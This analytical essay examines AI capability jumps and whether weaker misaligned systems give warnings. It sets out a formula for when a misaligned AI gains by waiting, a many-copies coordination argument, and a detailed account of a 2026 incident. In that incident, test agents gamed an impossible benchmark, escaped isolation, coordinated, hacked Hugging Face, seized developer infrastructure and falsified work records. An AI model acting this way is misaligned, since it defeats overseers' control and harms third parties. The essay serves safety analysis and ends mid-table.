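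The timing of superintelligence also doesn't indicate whether it would be misaligned, but it does affect how much time people have to find out. By November 2026, thezvi reports, Christiano was predicting very rapid progress very soon and calling for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape.

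## How large the steps between AI systems have been

Progress can be fast without any one system being much better than the last, so the size of the steps needs separate evidence. In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about it mostly by citing opposing examples, such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the Chicago reactor. Such examples can't show how common jumps are. Counting jumps in past technologies and comparing the scores of successive AI models provide better evidence of that.

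### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridges, book printing, explosives and chess programs. The researchers picked areas where they thought they might find a jump, and offered a bounty for suggestions. For each area, they looked for historical data on something measurable, such as the length of the longest bridge.

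Suppose a record had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units, and five years later a new record reached 800. AI Impacts counts that as 100 years of progress in 5 years, or a 95-year jump. It called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. It also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new record departed from it.

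Of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 12 had at least one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps. Grace (2020), summarizing the work, adds five events that produced robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. On average, about 1.4% of new data points in a trend were large, robust jumps. AI Impacts treats these figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies, because its researchers deliberately searched for jumps.

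Some counts of jumps depend heavily on which curve one extends. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven jumps between 1637 and 1876 if one expects linear or exponential growth, but it never jumped more than ten years ahead of the trend if one fits a hyperbola.

Neither of the AI trends in the study had a ten-year jump. The trends were the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. The researchers had only two years of earlier contest results to compare with AlexNet's.

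Large jumps were more common in single features of a product than in its overall performance. AI Impacts defines "features" as individual good qualities, such as a ship's size, and separates them from measures that come close to the product's whole purpose. Of the 16 trends in features, 11 had a jump that was more than a century ahead of trend, compared with none of the six trends in overall performance. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in the cost-effectiveness of explosives, though the evidence was weak. These results support the expectation that AI's general usefulness will grow smoothly, but a dangerous skill may behave more like a feature and improve suddenly.

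AI Impacts concluded from this kind of evidence that a large jump around the arrival of AGI was unlikely by default. It found the arguments that AGI would be different "uncompelling, but not decisively so". That seems a reasonable starting point, but none of the technologies in the study did a growing share of its own research.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also works badly for a field moving as fast as AI. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a ten-year jump would be 140 points, nearly twice the 72 points that separate GPT-4 from the weakest model in Epoch AI's data. A one-year jump would be far too small to count in the study, yet it could put the first dangerous system 14 points above anything developers had worked with.

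### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued for several years about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems, but larger versions suddenly did much better.

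Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric produced most of these leaps. Suppose an answer has ten digits and the model gets each digit right with the same independent probability. If we only give credit for a perfect answer, its score is that probability to the tenth power:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of a perfect answer |
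|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model gets steadily better at predicting individual digits, while its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, the sudden gains mostly became smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

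Even so, the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters for harm, because a software exploit usually either works or doesn't. The smooth score is still useful as a warning if somebody knows which smaller skills to measure.

Later work suggests that the choice of metric doesn't explain every sudden gain. Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks, even with metrics that give partial credit, models do no better than guessing until their error in predicting text falls below a certain point. But some of these gains can be predicted. Snell and colleagues (2024) found that training a weaker model directly on a task can bring out the ability early, and in some cases they used this to predict what models trained with up to four times as much computing power could do.

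A similar pattern has appeared in much stronger models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles that an AI has to work out without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the best AI systems show a "more binary-like pattern". Once they understand how a puzzle works, they generally finish it about as efficiently as people do. The test's makers had expected that even an AI that solved a puzzle might need far more moves than a person. Because skill can depend on understanding in this way, an AI could be hopeless at an unfamiliar computer network and then become good at it after one more small improvement.

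### Record scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI combines many tests, so it is less sensitive to the quirks of any one of them. These are the successive record scores in Epoch AI's data from GPT-4 to the summer of 2026:

| Record holder | Released | Score | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 1.1 |
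| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 |
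| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 |

All but two of the 17 steps are between 0.3 and 3.2 points. The other two came from o1-mini and o1, the first reasoning models to hold the record. These two steps make up 35% of the total rise, so a danger threshold placed at random on this stretch of the scale would have had about a one in three chance of falling within one of them. On average, the first system to pass the threshold would have exceeded it by 1.8 points, or six to seven weeks of progress at the recent pace. If the 17 steps had been equal, the average would have been 1.1 points.

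By AI Impacts' method, o1 arrived about 19 months early, because the record had been rising by only 6 points a year. Later steps were small again, but the record kept rising by about 14 points a year. AI Impacts found a similar pattern in superconductors. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year until 1987, when it jumped by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at that rate, and it then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. A jump that begins a faster trend adds to the overshoot and also leaves people less time afterwards.

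The steps since June have been larger. GPT-6 Astra scored about 167 in September, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. Google released its Gemini 4 models between the two, so the 7-point gain may have come in smaller steps. Epoch AI's trend from before Astra would have put the record at 168 by mid-November (90% interval 164.5 to 174.1). Fable 5.2 is about five months ahead of that trend and at the top of that interval. Faster progress of the kind METR found at Anthropic could explain this without a jump.

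The table probably makes the steps look smaller than they were for any one company. Google's best score rose 7.2 points, from 145.8 in June 2025 to 153.1 that November, while OpenAI's releases filled part of the gap in the overall record. If a company learns mostly from its own models, that 7.2-point step matters more than the smaller steps in the table. But rivals have caught up quickly. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, and that the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. A company that had made a very large jump would probably have stayed ahead for longer, unless others could copy it easily.

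Seventeen steps are also too few to rule out rare jumps. If 1.4% of steps were huge, as in AI Impacts' trends, a run of 17 would still contain no huge step about 79% of the time. The same caution applies to Google DeepMind's continuity assumption, which relies on this sort of record.

### Sharp moves on single tests

Scores on individual tests have risen much more abruptly. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3, and six weeks later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. The models came from different companies, so the difference isn't one company's progress over six weeks. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize's president calls Astra "a meaningful step change" both in solving new environments and in learning to do so efficiently.

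The test's setup made a bigger difference than the change of model. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that ARC Prize's standard version of the test removes the model's record of its reasoning after every move. When Astra could keep that record, its score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%. So a developer or customer can take a large step in ability without any training, by giving an existing model a better memory, and a count of model releases would not include that step.

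Part of the abruptness comes from the way tests work. A test is only informative while models get some of it right and some of it wrong, and Epoch AI notes that most tests reach their ceiling within one to three years. The ECI links each test to the overall scale by an S-shaped curve, which is flat near 0% and 100% and steep in between. In Epoch AI's data, a version of GPT-5 nano with an ECI of 138.8 solved 8% of a set of very hard mathematics problems from FrontierMath. A version of GPT-5 mini, 3.15 points higher, solved 19%. On an S-curve drawn through those two results, the scores after each further 3.15-point increase would be 39%, 63% and 82%. The larger gains in the middle of the curve look like a breakthrough even though the underlying ability rises by the same amount each time.

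The same curve roughly fits a large jump in mathematics scores. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier and Fable 5 scored 88%. The two models are 12.5 points apart on the ECI, and on the curve above, a gain of that size would raise a score from 9% to about 84%. This is only a rough check, because Epoch AI corrected the problem set between the two results and the curve comes from an easier tier. But it suggests that a startling gain on one test can be consistent with steady general progress.

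S-curves don't explain why skills improve by such different amounts in the same release. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. Astra, less than two months later, solved 88.0%. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, the score rose only from 65.7% to 72.6% between the same two models. Both scores started near the middle of the range, where gains show up most clearly. Tests differ in how steep their curves are, but it seems likely that the skills themselves also improved by different amounts.

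The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found that hacking ability was rising faster in 2026 than its earlier trend implied. Hacking results from several sources now agree, so the faster rise is less likely to be a quirk of one test.

Anthropic's models have also improved unevenly. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the score for controlling a simulated two-armed robot rose from 27.6% with Fable 5.1 to 64.9% with Fable 5.2, while the score on a coding test rose from 56.3% to 69.9%. In June, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported that Fable 5 had made the largest jump between consecutive frontier releases on Mercor's software engineering test, from 45.3% to 65.5%. But Fable 5 raised the overall ECI record by only 0.8 points that month.

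### A smooth average of sudden skills

The average of several skills can rise steadily even when each skill improves in a single jump. Suppose twelve skills each go from 0 to 100 in a different month of the year. Their average rises by about 8.3 points every month, so someone watching only the average would see no jumps.

A general index could therefore keep rising smoothly even in a month when AI hacking ability jumps past the danger threshold. The ECI is especially unlikely to show such a jump because it includes almost no cybersecurity tests. Even if an index did test hacking, a 50-point improvement in that one skill would raise a simple average of fifty skills by only 1 point.

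Some skills can also stay the same or get worse from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports gains of 5 to 9 points over the September model on several tests of professional and scientific work, but thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that results on high-level biology tests got slightly worse. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work, although they had the two highest scores on the ECI. These models still lack something that the index doesn't capture well. If a later model has it, what AI can do in practice could improve much more than the index does.

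Christiano and Yudkowsky could each be right about part of the record, because general ability has mostly come in small steps while particular skills have sometimes come quickly. Overshoot depends partly on whether the last skill an AI needs to do serious harm comes suddenly.

### Steps that outsiders don't see

The public record also leaves out models that companies haven't released. Suppose a developer finishes a model every month, each 1.2 points better than the last, and releases every fourth one. The public then sees steps of 4.8 points instead of the 1.2 that staff see. If progress is 14 points a year, a model that stays inside the company for six months before release is 7 points ahead of the public trend when the developer finishes it. If progress has doubled in speed, it is 14 points ahead.

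According to Globaia, METR's figure for Anthropic's pace is higher than the company's own published figure mainly because of unreleased models. OpenAI abandoned its plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, so the public went straight from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as its first *externally released* model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which leaves open whether an internal model met it first.

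Restricted releases also make it harder for outsiders to measure the steps between systems. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, but OpenAI offers it only to approved security customers. Most outside researchers can't test how far ahead of the last model it is, or whether its skills developed gradually.

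A developer can use its intermediate models to catch problems early, so large steps between public releases don't necessarily mean a large overshoot. But a bank or a government can only prepare for the abilities it knows about. The smaller steps between intermediate models help them only if the developer checks each model for dangerous skills and tells them what it finds. The first dangerous system might also be one that the developer never released and used only for its own research.

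### The observation that would settle it

OpenAI has released figures for how the perplexity of its base models has improved over time and suggested using them to help pace development, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. Comparable figures from every company would show whether their internal models improve in small steps overall. But perplexity is an average over all kinds of text, so it could fall smoothly while one dangerous skill improved suddenly.

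A better test would track dangerous skills directly. Before finishing each new model, a developer would forecast its scores on skills such as finding software flaws, writing exploits and avoiding detection. Independent testers would then score every substantial internal model on tests that gave partial credit and were hard enough that no model came near the maximum score. They would give each model the best tools and memory available, so that nobody later mistook a better setup for a jump in the model's own ability.

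A long run of accurate forecasts would favour Christiano's view, especially if it continued while AI took over more of the research, but it could never completely rule out a jump. Showing with 95% confidence that jumps occur in fewer than 1.4% of steps would take about 210 models in a row without one. Evidence for Yudkowsky's view could come much faster, because a single model whose hacking score was years ahead of its forecast, with no intermediate version, would show that a dangerous skill can arrive in one large step.

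## Whether weaker dangerous systems reveal themselves

Small steps in capability between systems help people only if the weaker misaligned systems do something noticeable. An AI just above the danger threshold might act early and fail, which would give its developer a fault to study and other companies a reason to check their own models. Or it might behave well until it, or a successor with the same aims, is capable enough to succeed.

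Christiano and Shah expect many early failures, whereas Yudkowsky expects a capable AI to hold back until it is sure that nobody can catch it. Both views allow for clumsy misbehaviour by weak models, so seeing some of it is little evidence for either. They differ about what happens as models improve. If weaker systems reveal themselves, misbehaviour should gradually become more serious, and people should catch most of it. If stronger systems wait, incidents should become less frequent at some point, and developers would probably credit their own safety work.

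### When waiting pays

Waiting makes sense only for an AI that wants something beyond its current task. An agent that cares only about today's test score gains nothing by holding back until next year.

An AI with longer-lasting aims has to weigh its chances. Suppose it has a probability p of succeeding if it acts now, and a higher probability, P, once AI is stronger. In the meantime its developer will replace it n times, and its aims have a chance s of surviving each replacement. It does better to wait if

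sⁿ × P > p

Suppose p is 10%, P is 80% and s is 70%. With five replacements to go, waiting gives a 13% chance of success, which is better than acting now. With six, waiting gives only 9%, so the AI should act at once.

If developers reach the stronger AI in two big steps, the weaker AI's aims only have to survive two replacements, but they probably won't last through twenty small ones. Small steps would then help people both by keeping the first dangerous system weak and by giving it a reason to act while it is weak. The formula doesn't include calendar time, so twenty small steps in three months give an AI as much reason to act early as twenty in ten years, though people would have much less time to notice.

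All this assumes the AI can accurately estimate its chances of success. A real AI might be badly wrong, and an overconfident one would act too soon.

### Many copies of one model

Developers run thousands of copies of each model, and if the model is misaligned, so is every copy. Its successors may be misaligned too, because developers often build a new model by training an old one further or by repeating much the same training process. A misaligned AI that helps build the next one could also pass on its aims. There might then be no aligned AI to expose the misaligned ones. All the copies could wait for the best moment and act together, and people might never recover.

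An AI also has much less reason to act early if its replacement shares its aims, because it then loses little by being replaced. If s is 95% instead of 70% in the example above, waiting is better than acting early with up to 40 replacements to go.

On the other hand, having more copies creates more chances for one to give itself away. If 1,200 copies each have an independent 0.1% chance of doing so, there is a 70% chance that at least one does. If they always make the same choice in the same circumstances, the chance stays at 0.1%. The chance of exposure therefore depends heavily on how similarly the copies behave when they have different tasks and have seen different things.

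Shah doesn't find the many-copies argument compelling. He thinks it assumes a jump in what the AI systems can do as a group, from barely being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a coordinated takeover. The usual reasons to expect gradual progress apply to a group of systems as well as to a single one. He also lists several ways people could get a warning:

- an AI too incompetent to have clear aims does something bad, and people can see that stronger versions would deceive them;
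- a misaligned AI tries to deceive people and they catch it;
- a misaligned AI expects its developer to replace it, so it tries a plan that will probably fail;
- a researcher demonstrates convincingly that an AI is misaligned;
- another AI demonstrates it.

Shah agrees that shared aims make the last of these less likely, but thinks they basically don't affect the others unless there is a jump.

One version of the argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability. It separates the ability to take over from the ability to deceive people and the ability to judge whether a takeover would succeed. All three could improve gradually, but if deception and judgement come first, the first AI to attempt a takeover will have good reason to expect success. Shah asks in reply why such an AI wouldn't already have deceived people about smaller things. This reply seems strong, because to leave no trace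 an AI would have to be careful about everything, including cheating on a test, long before it had any prospect of taking over. The agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 were not that careful.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from one another and from the internet, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of these agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

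Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them then took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

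In each ExploitGym task, an agent must attack a program through one particular weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof, but the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be attacked that way. The trouble began when agents stuck on these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them, so they tried to learn how that program worked. They thought they might find clues on Hugging Face.

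Wijk and colleagues had AI tools classify why 100 agents joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several reasons. Of the 100, 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 sought credentials or infrastructure that the group could share. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how agents got their answers, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

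Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical. A few refused to take part or blocked particular tactics, but of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% quickly joined in. Early accounts made the agents sound more innocent than they were. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were not explicitly hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

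### How long it took people to notice

People at OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
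| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym but advise that the test needn't stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' messages overload an internal service. OpenAI finds that they have taken control of it, and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it |
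| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI reveals unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity with the Hugging Face attack and stops the test |

OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began and about eight weeks after the team's first sighting. It did so partly because its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. The agents had gone from their first foothold at Hugging Face to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours.

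Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. The staff who handled the June alert knew about the message board, but OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not see its significance. So part of the delay came from people not passing on or understanding what their colleagues had found, which better monitoring alone wouldn't fix.

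The developer's response didn't end the attack either. Early on 12 July a large batch of agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The researchers don't know why, but they suspect some outside process killed the agents. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day, and those agents turned back to OpenAI's own network. By 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. That same day, agents running on a different internal model used material the earlier ones had left behind to regain control of the service where the attack had started.

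OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what was going on. It reported that all work with that family of research models had been shut down by 23 July, and it stopped all training and use of the main model two days later. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI eventually wants shutdowns to be automatic.

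Another case from the same summer, involving a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, took longer to reach the authorities. It dates from 18 June, and the government heard about it on 10 September, 12 weeks later. The developer may have known for part of that time without telling anyone, so slow detection may explain only some of the delay. The effect is much the same, though, for a government that has to protect its own systems.

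These delays would matter more if AI were improving faster. At 15 points a year, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 2.3 points in eight weeks and 3.5 in twelve. At ten times that pace, it would rise by about 23 points in eight weeks and 35 in twelve.

### What the incidents say about early failure

The July attack fits the hopeful view quite well. The models could break into a company's servers, but they were nowhere near able to take over, and the damage fell far short of the large-scale harm that defines the danger threshold. They misbehaved openly and in huge numbers, and left a record that investigators could read. This happened long before they could get away with much, as Shah predicted. OpenAI then halted the models responsible and slowed its work on others.

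It was not an isolated event, either. The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 incidents of unsanctioned behaviour across 122 evaluations during cyber testing, or about one for every six evaluations, according to a report discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026). If weak systems misbehave that often, developers should have plenty of failures to learn from.

Developers might also catch the next incident sooner. OpenAI monitors many of its models by having another AI read their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It hadn't applied this monitoring to the tests involved in the attack. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But it had improved those monitors using what it learned from this incident, so catching this attack would be easier than catching an unfamiliar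 kind of misbehaviour. The AI safety researcher Adam Gleave says in The Cognitive Revolution that developers could build real-time alerts because the logs already existed, even if there would be too many false alarms to block every suspicious action automatically.

How people found out is less reassuring. OpenAI intervened twice in July, and both times the agents had already taken control of part of its infrastructure. The first time, they had also crashed it. A group that drew less attention might have gone on for longer. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents often thought about how to get past automated checks but very rarely about hiding from people. At least 20% were interested in falsifying the records of their own work, and about 7% did so in small tests, but the reasoning investigators saw was always about fooling the scorer.

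Even this finding is less certain than it sounds. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them. They didn't catch it lying, but it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

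The agents also had no reason to wait. As far as anyone can tell, most of them were trying to pass a test, or to help other agents pass, before their time ran out. Their behaviour is good evidence about systems with short-term aims, but it is little evidence about a system whose aims are years away.

A system that was successfully waiting wouldn't appear in a list of incidents. Suppose someone thought before July that there was a 20% chance that some existing model was waiting. The careless agents would probably have attacked Hugging Face whether or not a more patient model existed, so the attack should barely change that estimate. It does count against the stronger claim that *every* misaligned model capable of serious hacking will hide until it can win.

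Some details fit the many-copies argument well. The agent that started the main message board was running out of time, so it handed its research to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. Others deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. These agents acted as though the project would continue after their own runs ended, which weakens Shah's hope that an AI facing replacement will act rashly.

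None of them told a person, either. The investigators' search found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought that reporting wasn't their job, or couldn't see how to do it. If agents made this choice independently, finding no reports in 1,300 transcripts would suggest, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one agent in 400 would report. But these agents read the same messages and mostly ran on the same model, so their choices weren't independent. The result may not hold for other models or for agents with an obvious way to report. Even so, it would be unwise to rely on one copy of a model to report the others.

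### What counts as a warning shot

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". People use the phrase in two ways, and confusing them causes some of the disagreement about whether to expect warning shots. Some people mean an event that does real damage, such as killing someone or costing millions of dollars, and so gets the attention of people who had ignored the evidence. Shah uses it more broadly, for anything that could persuade experts that there is a problem, which can include a failure that developers catch during training.

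The July attack easily meets Shah's standard. It also prompted a leading developer to delay its own work, which a laboratory experiment might not have done. But a warning is most useful for preventing the kind of failure that produced it. OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unknown agents, which should make a similar attack less likely. The training would also remove some of the conditions that made this misbehaviour so visible. If it taught a model only to avoid behaviour that gets it caught, the next warning could be much harder to notice.

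The last section of Patel's podcast interview with Cotra, one of the investigators, is titled "The clearest warning shot we might ever get". That could be true even if later models are no more malicious, because people will see less of what the models do wrong if the models get better at anticipating what people will notice.

### Christiano's reading

Christiano argued for years that people would probably see failures like this one before a catastrophe. Now that they have, he is more alarmed. In the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks on advanced AI, he said recent events were roughly what he would expect to see shortly before something really bad happened.

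80,000 Hours, which published the lectures, summarises his view as being that the July attack followed "almost the same arc" as an attempted AI takeover would. The agents were trying to get a high score on a task they couldn't do honestly. They escaped their restrictions, worked together, and gained control of the computers that ran their own test. According to the summary, the attack differed from a takeover attempt mainly in that the agents didn't see people as obstacles and didn't aim to take over completely.

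The comparison is useful because each step made sense for agents whose only goal was to pass, and nobody had to give them a desire for power. But it doesn't show that the missing steps would follow as easily. The agents mostly ignored people, so treating people as opponents would be a big change in behaviour, even if the reasoning behind it were simple. The reasoning would be that people can shut down the test, so an agent can be sure of its score only if it stops them.

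Christiano also expects recovery to be much harder with a stronger model. In thezvi's paraphrase of an interview on Patel's podcast, he said that humanity might struggle to recover if a similar incident involved "GPT-10", a hypothetical, far more capable successor. The company might be unable to afford to undo what the agents had done. In the actual incident, on 20 July alone, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages, and it had to rebuild an entire cluster. It could do this because the agents weren't fighting back and its staff could still understand what the agents had done.

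thezvi thinks this claim about recovery is a crux for many people, and suspects that they don't believe it. He accepts the basic logic but lists milder ways such an incident could end. The AI might get its reward and lose interest in controlling anything else. It might decide that the whole plan was too risky, or people might notice in time. The July agents don't offer much support for the idea that an AI would stop once it had what it needed. They already had answers that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted, and they kept going for days because they weren't sure. A more capable model might be better at realising it had done enough, or it might find more things to be unsure about.

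### Evidence that could separate the two views

Some of the most useful questions about the July incident are still open. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, and how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine such questions after serious incidents, including whether the behaviour emerged suddenly and whether the developer's remedies would address its cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months. If the tendency to cheat grew gradually in training, that would support the hopeful view, because developers could have anticipated it. OpenAI's own later review found that the research model tried to probe its surroundings and contact other agents more often as a training run progressed.

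Researchers could test for waiting more directly by giving a model many staged chances to misbehave, varying how likely detection seemed and how much the model stood to gain. A careless model would misbehave at about the same rate throughout, while one that waits for good opportunities would misbehave mainly when it seemed safe. Researchers could also tell some copies that their developer was about to replace them, varying whether the replacement shared their aims. If the copies act early only when the replacement has different aims, they are making the calculation that the many-copies argument describes.

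Such experiments have to be large. If a model misbehaves once in a thousand opportunities, researchers need about 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. The experiments also have to be convincing, because a model that recognises a staged opportunity will behave well for the same reason that it behaves well under supervision.

Old records could help with this problem, since a model can't tailor its past behaviour to a monitor built later. Developers could keep full logs from each generation of models and search them again whenever their monitoring tools improved. If the new tools found only more clumsy cheating, that would be some evidence that the earlier models weren't hiding anything worse. Plans that the models had concealed from earlier monitors would show that at least some systems had been waiting, and roughly how capable a model has to be before it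 starts doing so.

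## Whether fixes found on a weaker system hold for a stronger one

If weaker systems misbehave openly, developers can catch them and try to fix the problem. After the July attack, for example, OpenAI began training its models to stop when a task is impossible. But the next models will be better at hacking and at guessing what people check. Catching the first dangerous system while its capabilities are still modest lowers the risk only if what developers learn from fixing it also works on its successors.

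A developer can carry a fix over to a stronger model in two ways. One is to keep training the fixed model until it becomes stronger, in which case the good behaviour has to persist through all the later training. The other is to build a new model and apply the same method to it. Reapplying the method is probably easier, because the developer can adjust it if someone notices that it has stopped working.

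### Why small steps should help

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, compares alignment to aviation safety. If metal fatigue in an engine causes a crash, regulators can order engine inspections without a grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. Testing also often finds a fault before anyone is hurt. Decker expects people to make AI safe in the same way, one problem at a time.

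Applying fixes from a weaker system to a stronger one works best when each new system resembles the last, because developers then test each fix on a system much like the one where they found it. If a fix fails, they face a system only slightly stronger than one they have already handled.

Each aligned system could also help to check the next. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes this plan as a chain of agents. Agent N and human researchers gather evidence on whether Agent N+1 is covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the evidence is good enough, Agent N+1 helps to assess Agent N+2, and so on up to superintelligence. The hope is that each agent will be able to align the next if the gap between them stays small. Bowkis and colleagues think the plan could go badly wrong.

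According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano expects that stopping models from cheating and building better graders, which score a model's work in training, will help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes AI will find a solution during the intelligence explosion.

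### Ten failures, repaired by AI

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested part of this hope in an August study at Anthropic, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (caving in to whatever the user believes). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the rules barred the agents from having a model imitate a stronger one.

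The agents received scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure but never saw the test questions. If their score on any benchmark didn't improve, their overall score was zero. Chen and colleagues then tried the best methods on a benchmark the agents didn't know about, on larger models, and in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. They also ran two experiments on stronger models.

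| Models under repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Small models with 2 to 7 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) | Less misbehaviour on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures |
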